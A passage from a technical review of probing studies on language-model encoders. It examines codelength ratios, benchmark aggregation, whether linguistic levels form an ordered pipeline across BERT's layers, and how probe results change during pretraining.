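|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 bits | 400 bits | 100 bits | 25% |
| B | 1,000 bits | 900 bits | 225 bits | 25% |
| C | 1,000 bits | 150 bits | 100 bits | 67% |

Tasks A and B have the same ratio, although B's codelength is still more than twice A's. Tasks A and C end with the same codelength, but C has a much worse ratio because the words alone already determined most of its labels. The ratio measures how much training improved the encoder for a task, not how well the trained encoder represents it. In that respect it resembles the share of error removed, but its baseline is a random encoder instead of a lexical one.

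The ratio of the trained encoder's code length to the random encoder's also depends on dataset size. Suppose describing the probe takes 10,000 bits with either encoder, and each label then takes 0.1 bits with the trained encoder and 0.5 with the random one. With 10,000 labels, the totals are 11,000 and 15,000 bits, a ratio of 73%. With a million labels, they are 110,000 and 510,000 bits, a ratio of 22%. Descriptions of real probes get longer with more data, so the effect would be less extreme, but it still makes small datasets look harder to learn.

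Müller-Eberstein and colleagues acknowledge that their linear probe may miss the information needed for question answering and inference, so a high ratio on those tasks may reflect the probe's limits. Genre, annotation scheme and how a task is recast into token labels also affect the two codelengths in ways that dividing one by the other doesn't remove.

Ratios from different studies may measure different things. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues randomise the whole encoder, so their ratio includes what the model has learned about individual words. Voita and Titov keep ELMo's trained word layer, so the percentages in the table above mostly reflect what ELMo has learned about context.

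The ratio is much more useful within a single task. If the labels, the probe and the random starting point stay the same, a fall from 60% to 50% between two stages of training means the encoder has become better suited to the task. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues mainly use it to follow each task over training.

### Ranking encoders over many datasets

Another approach is to compare encoders on each task rather than compare tasks with each other. For *Holmes* (2024), Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 208 English datasets covering 66 phenomena, grouped into morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. They had reviewed 274 earlier probing studies, covering 289 tasks and 161 models, and found that only three models had results on more than a fifth of the tasks. They therefore ran the same procedure on 59 models, training a linear probe on the last layer of each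 with five random seeds. They scored classification tasks by macro-F1 and tasks with numerical labels by a correlation.

To combine these scores, they calculate each model's mean winning rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins. Suppose models A, B and C score 97, 96 and 90 on word class, and 80, 85 and 60 on coreference. A wins both of its comparisons on word class and one of two on coreference, for a rate of 75%. B also gets 75%, and C gets 0%. The calculation never adds a word-class score to a coreference score, so differences in scale don't matter. But it ignores the size of each lead, so A's one-point lead over B on word class counts as much as B's five-point lead over A on coreference. A model's rate can also change when the benchmark adds or drops other models.

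The winning rate is useful for comparing encoders. For example, among models with up to 220 million parameters, five BERT-style models won 52% of their comparisons, while six left-to-right models won 21%. But the winning rate can't show that models encode syntax better than meaning. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average over all models is 50% on every dataset, however easy or hard.

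For that question, Waldis and colleagues return to the average scores. They conclude that models encode morphology and syntax strongly and the other three types less well. These averages mix F1 scores with correlations, and two-class datasets with datasets that have dozens of classes. Waldis and colleagues note that the number of labels affects the scores. Datasets with many labels, such as those for word class, cluster around 0.3, while two-class datasets mostly score between 0.6 and 0.9. A type of phenomenon with more two-class datasets will therefore tend to look easier.

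Waldis and colleagues also measured selectivity and compression for every dataset. Both rise with the score, with rank correlations of about 0.65, and they take this as evidence that the scores are reliable. The correlations suggest that high scores seldom come from memorisation, but they don't put the datasets on a common scale.

### Accuracy across many studies

A review can also pool published results. Graichen and colleagues collected 1,557 accuracy scores from behavioural tests, not probes, in 76 studies covering 113 languages. Because the studies differ so much, they fitted a regression that estimates the effect of each phenomenon while accounting for model type, the individual model, the study and the amount of language technology available for the language.

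Accuracy was above average for word class and agreement, and below average for hierarchical structure, negation and argument structure. For the remaining phenomena, the estimates were too uncertain to tell. Accuracy rose by about seven points with each step up a five-level scale of support for a language. The regression has no separate term for the score expected from guessing, although the effect of the individual study may partly account for it. The estimate for agreement depends heavily on one study, which supplied 77% of the agreement scores.

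Results on BLiMP, the English benchmark of minimal pairs, are easier to compare because every item is a choice between two sentences, so guessing always gives 50%. In 11 papers that report each category separately, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for six categories closer to meaning, including the binding of pronouns and quantifiers. BLiMP also has human scores for each category, which provide a ceiling that probing tasks usually lack. The best model matched or exceeded the human scores in 7 of 11 categories.

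Graichen and colleagues sorted 147 probing studies by whether the probes had recovered the syntactic information. 85% of the studies reported that they had, and this share did not differ substantially between phenomena. The researchers see this as further evidence that successful probing is not a reliable measure of how well a model represents or uses syntax. Their three categories (recovered, mixed and not recovered) are too coarse to rank phenomena, since scores of 80% and 97% would usually both count as successes. Journals and conferences may also favour positive results.

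### What a study should report

Graichen and colleagues call for complete data and more standardised tasks, and note that only 11 of the 25 papers with BLiMP results give them by category. For a probing suite, complete data would include the following for each task:

- **Classes:** the number of items in each class for training and testing, and the score of a probe that always gives the most common answer.
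- **Metric:** both micro-F1 and macro-F1, with a statement of whether the "outside" or negative class counts.
- **Training data:** scores at several sample sizes, including one size that all tasks share.
- **Texts:** separate scores for each genre, from probes trained and tested within it.
- **Input:** whether the probe receives the spans, and how subwords count.
- **Scheme:** the exact corpus release and any labels that the researchers merged or dropped, along with agreement between annotators.
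- **References:** the raw scores of a lexical baseline and a random encoder, with a statement of which weights are random.
- **Codelength:** the type of code, the separate costs of the probe and the labels, and the absolute number of bits for the trained and random encoders.

Raw values matter more than any single summary because readers can use them to calculate gains, error reductions and ratios, but can't recover the raw values from a ratio alone.

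Even with better reporting, only a matched design can remove some of the differences between tasks. OntoNotes makes such a design possible for word class, constituents, entities, semantic roles and coreference. A team could select the documents that have all five kinds of annotation and draw the same number of training items for each task. The entity data would limit this number to at most about 128,000. Text, genre and sample size would then be the same for all five tasks, and the remaining differences would come from the labels and from how many vectors each probe receives. Dependencies and inference could be added only after someone annotated them on the same documents.

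## Whether the levels follow one another through the layers

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of comparing tasks by keeping the task fixed and comparing the layers of one encoder, because the labels, texts and balance of classes are then the same for every score. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, the best-known study of this kind, Tenney and colleagues applied edge probing to BERT layer by layer and concluded that word class appears earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. However, this order depends on comparing layers across tasks, which reintroduces the differences between tasks.

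### Two ways to calculate a task's average layer

Tenney and colleagues summarised each task by an average layer number, which they calculated in two ways.

The centre of gravity uses the layer weights s that the "mix" version of an edge probe learns. They are positive and add up to one, and layer 0 is the context-free word embedding. For an encoder with L layers, the centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

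E_s[ℓ] = Σ ℓ · s⁽ℓ⁾, summed over layers 0 to L

The expected layer uses a series of separate probes. The probe P⁽⁰⁾ receives only layer 0, P⁽¹⁾ receives a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to P⁽ᴸ⁾, which receives a mix of all layers. The gain at layer ℓ is the improvement in F1 when the probe is allowed to use that layer as well:

Δ⁽ℓ⁾ = F1(P⁽ℓ⁾) − F1(P⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾)

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

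E_Δ[ℓ] = Σ ℓ · Δ⁽ℓ⁾ / Σ Δ⁽ℓ⁾, summed over layers 1 to L

The table works through both measures for an invented encoder with three layers above its word embeddings.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class: learned weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Word class: F1 with layers up to this one | 88 | 95 | 96 | 97 | – |
| Word class: gain | – | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
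| Coreference: learned weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Coreference: F1 with layers up to this one | 75 | 77 | 82 | 90 | – |
| Coreference: gain | – | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2.4 |

For word class, the centre of gravity is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2. The expected layer is (1 × 7 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1) / 9 = 1.3. Both measures place word class below coreference, which is the pattern Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT.

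### The results for BERT-large

These are the averages for BERT-large, which has 24 layers:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Word class | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |

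The expected layers of the five levels in the claim follow the order of the traditional pipeline. The centres of gravity follow it too, except that semantic roles come slightly before dependencies. Tenney and colleagues found the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base, where each task sat at about the same relative depth as in BERT-large.

The two measures emphasize different layers. For many tasks, most of the gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which are enough for a probe to guess many items, so that only the difficult ones need the later layers. They also observed that the largest weights tend to fall on or just above the last layers that still improve the score. This is likely because these later layers retain much of what earlier layers computed. A probe that needs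 layer 15 for its hardest items can often get the easy ones right from layer 15 too, so putting weight on layer 3 would add little.

The centre of gravity therefore mostly reflects where a probe finds the most complete information, while the expected layer reflects where most of the improvement occurs. Neither has to be the layer where the encoder computes the structure.

The table also shows a weakness of the centre of gravity. If a probe gave equal weight to all 25 sets of vectors, its centre of gravity would be exactly 12. The weights for relations and proto-roles were close to equal, which is why these tasks have centres of gravity of 12.83 and 12.72. These averages would place both tasks before constituents, but they reflect the near-equal weights and aren't evidence that BERT handles the tasks early. Tenney and colleagues therefore also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure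 how far each set of weights departs from an even spread. Weights for syntactic tasks tended to be more concentrated than those for semantic ones.

Apart from those for word class and coreference, the centres of gravity all lie between layers 12.72 and 13.75, a range of about one layer. The gap between dependencies and semantic roles is 0.12 layers. Differences this small are weak evidence for any order among these levels.

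The learned weights also depend on the length of the vectors. Suppose layers 5 and 15 are equally useful, but the vectors at layer 15 are three times as long. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, both layers contribute equally to the mix, but the centre of gravity is 7.5 instead of 10. Comparing tasks on the same encoder partly controls for this, because the vector lengths are the same for every task, but comparing encoders does not.

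### Why entities do not fit

In the traditional pipeline, entity recognition comes after parsing. Tenney and colleagues also place it between parsing and semantic roles in their paper's abstract and on their 2019 conference poster. But entity recognition has an expected layer of 4.64, which is earlier than the expected layer for dependencies. Tenney and colleagues leave entities out when they state the order in their results.

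Entity probes got many examples right as soon as they could use layer 1, then improved slowly over many later layers, so their average of 4.64 describes neither group of examples well. The average is low mostly because of easy names. "Nokia" is an organisation in nearly every sentence, so a probe needs hardly any context to label it. The later gains may come from finer distinctions, such as whether a place name stands for a city or a sports team.

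The comparison between entities and dependencies also uses two corpora, with entity labels from OntoNotes and dependency labels from the English Web Treebank. A different selection of names or web sentences could change which task comes first.

### "Toronto" and "china today"

Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through the layers. They used OntoNotes, which labels the same text for five of the tasks, and chose ambiguous sentences because most labels are uninteresting for this purpose. For example, 89% of word-class tags were already correct at layer 0.

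In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", "toronto" refers to a baseball team, though it usually refers to a city. According to the poster by Tenney and colleagues, by layer 2 or 3 the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing acted on, but its entity label changed from geopolitical entity to organisation only in layers 3 to 7. The entity label, which belongs lower in the pipeline, therefore changed after the semantic role was in place.

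The other example begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is the name of a broadcaster. The probes' word-class label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and their entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The agent role became a candidate in layers 6 to 9. These changes happen to follow the pipeline's order.

Tenney and colleagues interpret the Toronto example as a revision in which BERT first classifies "Toronto" as a city, then identifies its semantic role, and then corrects the entity type. The probes show this sequence but don't show that the role caused the correction. The role alone couldn't have determined the entity type, because "Toronto" is also the thing acted on in "he visited Toronto", where it still names a city. The words "playoffs" and "hits" could have changed the entity label independently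 of the role. To test the explanation, a researcher could remove the information about the role from layer 3 and check whether the entity label still changes.

Tenney and colleagues themselves say that the pipeline order holds only on average and that individual sentences often depart from it.

### What an average can hide

An average layer describes a set of test items, and the mix of easy and hard items differs from task to task. In an extreme case, a task can have a higher average even though the encoder handles every kind of item earlier. Here are two invented tasks:

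| Task | Easy items become correct at | Hard items become correct at | Share of easy items | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | layer 3 | layer 13 | 90% | 4.0 |
| B | layer 2 | layer 12 | 30% | 9.0 |

Task B is solved one layer earlier than task A on both easy and hard items. Its expected layer is still five layers higher than A's, because most of its items are hard. If A were word class and B were coreference, the averages would look like the classical pipeline, but only because of the choice of test items.

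Items that are correct at layer 0 don't affect the expected layer, because the gains start at layer 1. For word class, the expected layer of 3.39 therefore describes only the few words that the probe needs context to label. Those that it can label using a single neighbouring word will lower the average.

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested how much context length affects the order in which BERT appears to process different tasks. Context length is the length of the span that a model has to process to make a prediction. For a dependency, this is roughly the stretch from a word to its head. They varied the proportions of short and long items in the test data for seven tasks and got 196 different rankings of the tasks. A fair comparison would match the tasks on context length or report a separate average for each length.

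The same data also can't show that one level depends on another. Even if word class became readable at layer 3 and coreference at layer 10, on perfectly matched items, BERT might still compute coreference directly from the words, without using word class. Each layer adds its results to the vector it received, so later layers can still draw on much of the original word information. In a strict pipeline, later steps must use the output of earlier ones. An intervention could provide evidence of this, for example if removing word class from the vectors at layer 3 stopped dependencies from becoming readable at layer 6. Tenney and colleagues made no such intervention, and they caution that observing a pattern doesn't show how the encoder uses it.

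The annotation scheme can also change which layers a probe relies on for a task, as Kuznetsov and Gurevych found for semantic roles. Centres of gravity shift during an encoder's training as well.

### GridLoc and the limits of layers

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the results of Tenney and colleagues and of Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, who had also argued in 2019 that BERT moves from surface features through syntax to meaning. Niu and colleagues concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support".

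They introduced a probe called GridLoc, which looks for information by token position as well as by layer. It also takes into account how the result varies between random seeds and between rounds of the probe's training. Each of these can affect a claim about layers:

- **Token position:** In "Nokia sold the factory because it needed money", information about the link between "Nokia" and "it" could be readable at one of the two words several layers before the other. A single average for coreference would hide this.
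- **Random seed:** A probe that starts from different random weights can learn a different mix of layers. If the centre of gravity varies by half a layer between runs, a difference of 0.12 layers between two tasks means nothing.
- **Training round:** Layer weights usually start out equal, which gives a centre of gravity of 12 in BERT-large. They move away from that value as the probe trains, so the result depends on when training stops. A task with little data may stay near 12 simply because its probe had few updates.

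Using GridLoc, Niu and colleagues found other regularities in BERT that were stronger than the order of layers, and they argue that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works. They don't conclude that BERT lacks linguistic organisation, and their claim is weaker than saying that the order Tenney and colleagues reported is wrong. Word class and coreference could still differ reliably in average depth, even if the levels between them have no stable order and a token's position matters more than the layer.

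### Probing one layer or several

Most recent studies probe each layer separately instead of mixing layers. This changes what a result about location means. Suppose an encoder makes a property readable at layer 1, where a probe's score rises from 60 to 90. The encoder may then keep the information or gradually lose it:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept: probe on this layer alone | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
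| Kept: probe on all layers so far | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Lost: probe on this layer alone | 60 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Lost: probe on all layers so far | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The cumulative probe gives the same scores whether the encoder keeps the information after layer 1 or loses it, because the probe can always use layer 1. It can show where information first becomes available, but it can't detect a loss. The single-layer probe detects the loss, but if the encoder keeps the information, its scores are flat from layer 1 onwards, and small random differences decide which layer looks best. A researcher who reports only the best layer might name layer 3, even though the information was available from layer 1.

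The two designs can therefore give different orders for the same encoder. A property that probes can recover from an early layer onward has a low expected layer, but its best single layer could be anywhere in the encoder.

### Eight tasks on 25 models

Models have changed since 2019. Most now process text from left to right, and many have far more layers and training data than BERT. Even among BERT-style models, linguistic information is found in different layers. It tends to be in deeper layers in ELECTRA and in earlier ones in XLNet.

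The broadest test of the pipeline on newer models is by Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, who probed 25 models from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B. Only an earlier version of the paper, the 2025 preprint *Echoes of BERT*, makes the claim about a pipeline. In that version they probed the models layer by layer on eight English tasks and reported the same broad arrangement in old and new models:

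| Part of the network | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early layers | word class, dependencies |
| Middle layers | entities, semantic roles |
| Later layers | coreference, relations |

This broadly supports the 2019 claim. It also places entities after dependencies, as the traditional pipeline does but the expected layers of Tenney and colleagues did not. The agreement between 25 models shows that the pattern isn't peculiar to BERT, but it doesn't answer the objection about easy items, because every model was tested on the same data. If the word-class items are mostly easy and the coreference items mostly hard, that difference will push all 25 models towards the same order.

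The abstract of the 2026 version describes tests of two properties in six languages, instead of eight tasks. The properties are lexical identity, meaning which dictionary word a form belongs to ("sell" for "sold"), and inflection, such as past tense or plural. Li and Subramani found that linear probes could read inflection from every part of the network, while lexical identity was prominent in the early layers and weakened with depth.

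The decline in lexical identity may also explain why word class appears early. A probe can label most words correctly by identifying the word, which is easiest in the early layers. A single-layer probe could therefore do well there even if the encoder has not completed any syntactic step. Hewitt and Liang's ELMo results fit this explanation, since random labels for each word were harder to learn from the second layer than from the first. A layer-by-layer study could test this explanation by running a control task at every layer and comparing selectivity as well as accuracy.

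Inflection poses a different problem for the idea of stages. The traditional hierarchy places it near the bottom, but probes can read it throughout the network, so it has no particular place in the order. Li and Subramani also report that in models that strongly compress their vectors in the middle layers, altering the vectors there was less effective at changing the output, although probe accuracy remained high. Probe accuracy at a layer is therefore an unreliable guide to how much that layer's information affects the output.

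### Boundaries between groups of layers

A pipeline suggests that layers fall into groups with different functions. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, looked for boundaries between such groups in eight Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They combined three signals of how much changes from one layer to the next:

1. how different the vectors are in their overall geometry
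2. how much the average macro-F1 of seven linguistic probes changes
3. how much the attention pattern changes

Zhang and colleagues averaged the vectors over all tokens in a paragraph, so their method doesn't show what happens at individual words. The combined signal had two clear peaks in every model. They used these peaks to divide the layers into local, intermediate and global segments, which they associate with words, sentence structure and discourse, respectively.

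To find out how certain the boundaries are, they repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The table gives the position of each boundary and the width of its 95% confidence interval, in layers.

| Model | Layers | First boundary | Width of interval | Second boundary | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 15 | 26 | 28 | 26 |
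| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 | 59 | 55 | 60 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 21 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 | 19 | 24 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 4 | 33 | 28 | 33 |

In six of the eight models, both intervals span 20 layers or more. Llama-2-7B has only 32 layers, so its two 22-layer intervals must overlap by at least 12 layers. The data therefore don't clearly separate its first boundary from its second. Only Qwen1.5-14B has boundaries that stay in nearly the same place.

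Zhang and colleagues argue that the wide intervals reflect gradual transitions rather than a failure of the method. That may be right, but one would also expect gradual transitions if the layers didn't form distinct groups. Zhang and colleagues had planned to compare the detected boundaries with random ones, but acknowledge that with only 20 trials this comparison had too little statistical power.

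If the three segments correspond to linguistic levels, different models divide their layers among those levels very differently. The global segment begins after layer 9 of 40 in Qwen1.5-14B and after layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The first boundary lies at 31% to 41% of the depth in the Llama models and at 5% to 25% in the Qwen models, and its position is almost unrelated to model size. On average, the segments take up 24%, 38% and 38% of the layers, close to the 20:40:40 split that Zhang and colleagues expected. They point out that the average is this close partly because the two generations of Qwen deviate in opposite directions and cancel each other out.

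When Zhang and colleagues added noise to one segment at a time, the output was most sensitive to noise in the local segment in four models, the intermediate one in three and the global one in Llama-3-70B. These results offer little support for a common sequence of stages. They also can't confirm or refute the order from word class to coreference, because the boundary signal averages the seven linguistic probes instead of tracking each one separately.

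### Word properties from frequency to emotion

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) found a finer ordering in *Where meaning lives*, a study of single words. They probed ten models for 58 properties, such as how common or concrete a word is, or how positive it feels. Most of these properties were based on human ratings or reaction times. Five of the models were BERT-style, and the other five were left-to-right models with up to 32 billion parameters.

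Tikhomirova and Wulff trained a linear probe on each layer separately and used selectivity as their main measure. They calculated an average layer for each property, weighting each layer by how far its selectivity exceeded the worst layer's. This average resembles a centre of gravity, but its weights come from the scores of separate probes, whereas Tenney and colleagues let one probe learn the weights.

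Properties such as frequency had lower averages than properties related to emotion and experience. The order was similar across models. The rank correlation between any two models was above 0.3, and it exceeded 0.7 for some pairs of the same type. This is good evidence for a shared tendency, although models with a correlation of only 0.3 can still differ greatly.

The layer profiles themselves depended on how the researchers obtained the vectors. They compared three methods:

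- the word on its own
- the word in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- an average over 50 natural sentences that contain the word

Words on their own gave sharper and later peaks. With either kind of context, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its highest value through large parts of the network. The order of the levels therefore depends on modest differences in information that is available throughout almost all of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that changing the method could matter about as much as changing the model.

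Even the choice between selectivity and the plain score, R², changed which layers were best. In the BERT-style models, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by R². A researcher who used only R² would have concluded that these properties are often found near the top of the network.

### Locations within a layer

A layer also has several parts, and most studies probe only its final output. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models, at eight points inside each layer. These include the output of the attention step, the intermediate values of the small network that follows it, and the normalisation steps before each.

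For the language models, a good fixed choice was the normalisation step just before the small network, at 60% of the depth. Probing there gave, on average, 86% of the improvement that the best location gave over the final layer's output. The best point within a layer also changed with depth, so a task's profile across layers depends on which point researchers probe. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors over whole texts for classification, and it is not yet known whether token-level tasks would change order if researchers probed a different part of each layer.

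### Evidence without probes

All the evidence so far depends on classifiers or regressions trained to predict human labels. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) looked for linguistic organisation in the geometry of the vectors alone. They call a token's vector a magnet if its direction predicts the lengths of the other vectors in the text. Vectors that point in a similar direction to the magnet are shorter than the rest if it is a repelling magnet, and longer if it is an attracting one.

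In 100 paragraphs of English, function words such as "the" tended to be repelling magnets in the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The correlation between being a repelling magnet and being a function word rather than a content word reached 0.8, and it declined in deeper layers. This shows that early layers treat the two classes of word differently, but not that they build phrases or dependencies, since an encoder can recognise "the" as a function word from its embedding.

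They then fine-tuned one copy of BERT to label parts of speech and another to classify sentiment. In each copy, they zeroed the strong magnets in one layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random tokens. The table shows accuracy at the lowest and highest layers.

| What they replaced with zeros | Word class | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: random tokens | 74.0% | 77.9% |
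| Layer 1: repelling magnets | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| Layer 12: random tokens | 92.9% | 90.4% |
| Layer 12: attracting magnets | 90.2% | 69.6% |

(The paper gives accuracies of 91.5% for word class and 94.9% for sentiment without any changes. The two figures may be the wrong way round, because accuracy on word class was 94.9% after changes to layers 10 and 11.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that early magnets matter for syntax and late magnets for meaning, which fits the pipeline. Their experiment is an intervention, so it is closer to a causal test than any of the probing results. Removing the early magnets lowered accuracy on word class far more than on sentiment, even compared with removing random tokens. But sentiment accuracy also fell, by 17 points more than with random tokens. This could be because later steps build on early ones or because the removal disrupts the whole encoder. The word-class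 accuracy of 6.8% suggests serious disruption, since labelling every word as a noun would probably do better.

The result for layer 12 has a simpler explanation. A BERT sentiment classifier usually uses only the vector at the marker that opens the input. No attention follows the last layer, so zeroing any other token's output there can't change the classification. If they zeroed the output of layer 12 and used this kind of classifier, the drop to 69.6% would mean that the opening marker was often among the magnets. The drop would then reflect which vector the classifier uses, not where BERT computes the sentiment. This problem affects the drops at layers 10 and 11 less, because attention can still carry information from other tokens to the marker.

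Both tasks also involve fine-tuning, which changes the encoder and may move task-specific information towards the top. Word class and sentiment are at opposite ends of the hierarchy, so the experiment doesn't test the order of constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing magnets only in BERT.

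## When each level appears in training and how far the levels overlap

The layer orders described so far come from fully trained encoders. Researchers can also save copies of an encoder, called checkpoints, during training and train a new probe on each one. The labels and texts stay the same, so changes in a task's score mainly reflect changes in the encoder.

### Word class before topic, grammar before facts

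In an early study of this kind, Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer recurrent language model on Wikipedia for 50 passes through the text. After each pass, they used SVCCA to compare its vectors with those of networks trained to predict word classes, semantic tags or topics. SVCCA finds directions in two sets of vectors that vary together on the same text. Its score runs from 0 to 1, but two copies of the language model with different random starting weights scored only about 0.64 against each other.

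In the recurrent layers, similarity was highest for word class and lowest for topic, which also took longest to settle. Similarity to the topic network rose over time but stayed below similarity to a network trained on shuffled topic labels.

Ordinary probes on the same model gave nearly constant scores throughout training, and Saphra and Lopez concluded that such probes can't track learning. Their checkpoints may have started too late, since each pass covered 227 million tokens and later work on BERT found that the steepest learning was over after 133 million.

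Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, for a million steps (updates of its weights) and saved about 62 checkpoints. They tested the checkpoints with linear probes from the 2019 token-labelling suite of Liu, Gardner and colleagues, and with tests that need no trained classifier. The average score on the linear probes came within 3% of its best after 20% of the steps, and the average on BLiMP's minimal pairs did so after 36%. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of the training, and many reasoning tests showed no stable improvement. The order was the same when the training text was only Wikipedia, only news or only stories.

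Part of the gap between grammar and facts could come from the tests, since a probe learns from labelled examples while RoBERTa had to fill in the facts without any. The BLiMP results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The linguistic probes all improved at a similar pace, so the study provides little evidence about the order in which the linguistic levels appear.

### 290 checkpoints of BERT

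Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tracked nine tasks separately during BERT-base training. They started with 29 published checkpoints from each of five runs, which lasted 2 million steps and used different random seeds. The first checkpoint after the untrained one was at step 20,000, when many scores had already nearly levelled off, so they trained new models from the same five starting points and saved another 29 checkpoints of each, almost all from the first 20,000 steps. They used 2,610 probes, one for each task at each of the 290 checkpoints.

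Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. After that, the tasks diverged:

| Task | Macro-F1 during training |
|---|---|
| Word class, topic | above 90% of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags | similar, but with more variation between runs |
| Dependencies, coreference | largest gains before step 10,000, then slow gains until about step 100,000 |
| Entities | slow gains that continue after step 100,000 |
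| Sentiment, inference | early gains and a second, small rise after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | some improvement after step 100,000, but mostly near the 50% baseline |

Topic appeared as early in training as word class here, whereas Saphra and Lopez found that it appeared later. The two studies used different encoders, measures and labels. The topic labels here were newsgroups, which are often obvious from a word such as "motorcycle", while Saphra and Lopez's labels were the 100 Wikipedia articles the words came from.

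The 90% threshold also makes tasks with high starting scores appear to converge earlier. A probe that scores 60 on an untrained encoder and 66 on the final one has passed 90% of its final score before training begins. The coreference probe started above 60, so its convergence time is hard to compare with that of a task that starts near zero.

The codelength ratio avoids part of this problem by comparing each checkpoint with the untrained encoder. It kept falling for word class after F1 levelled off, which means the labels became easier to extract even though the probe made about as many errors. Coreference, question answering and inference also gained little in F1 while their codelengths improved. For question answering, this suggests that BERT was learning something relevant that a linear probe couldn't turn into correct answers.

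BERT began improving on its training objectives much earlier than on the probes. Its errors in predicting hidden words began to fall after about 100 steps, while its probe scores began to rise after roughly 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues cite research showing that language models learn how common each word is before they make more use of context, which would explain the delay.

### Late gains within each level

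Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also broke down the scores for word class, entities and dependencies by label. Scores for most word classes changed little after step 10,000, but nouns continued to improve. Among entities, times and numbers levelled off early, while people, organisations, products and events improved later. Function words such as determiners form a small, closed set and appear constantly in BERT's training data, while names are an open set and many are rare.

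Among the dependency labels, relations marked by function words settled early, while relations between clauses took until about step 100,000. Modifiers then improved further, at about the same time as sentiment and inference. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that BERT was getting better at combining information across longer distances. The timing is consistent with this, but they didn't test it by sorting the dependencies by length.

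Given these results, it is misleading to say that BERT learns one whole level and then the next. A probe may become able to read the word classes of "the" and "Nokia" at quite different times in training, because "the" is far more common. Comparing the levels while controlling for word frequency would show how much of their order remains.

### Layers separate late

The probes' centres of gravity, their average layers, moved down into the lower half of BERT between steps 100 and 1,000, then rose together until about step 10,000. The tasks spread out only after that, and their positions settled by about step 500,000. Topic moved towards the lower layers, sentiment and inference moved towards the higher ones, and question answering rose less.

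Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the traditional pipeline emerges late in training. Their result supports late specialisation, but it is weaker evidence for that particular pipeline, because the levels that Tenney and colleagues placed in order in 2019 (word class, dependencies, entities and coreference) all moved towards the middle layers. The clearest separation involves topic, sentiment and inference, which weren't in the 2019 study. The suite also repeats sentiment and inference labels on every token, which favours layers where each vector reflects the whole text.

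### Other genres and fine-tuning

The timing was similar when Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar kinds of text. Scores still rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and entity scores still improved for longer than word-class scores. Continued training improved sentiment scores more on tweets than on film reviews. There was no period when only the scores on unfamiliar text improved.

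They also fine-tuned whole encoders, starting from steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million of pretraining. For most tasks, scores rose most between steps 1,000 and 20,000, reaching around 90% to 95% by step 20,000. Fine-tuning from step 5,000 wasn't enough to reach that range. Word-class tagging could reach its final score even from an untrained encoder, because fine-tuning alone supplied what the task needs. Dependency scores kept improving with pretraining up to the last checkpoint, and question answering became usable only after step 20,000.

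The early gains matter for languages with less text than English. Ten thousand training steps cover 133 million subwords, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count at least 60 languages with that much text in OSCAR, a collection of web text. They didn't train models in those languages, so the count is an estimate of where the approach might work.

### Measuring overlap with subspace angles

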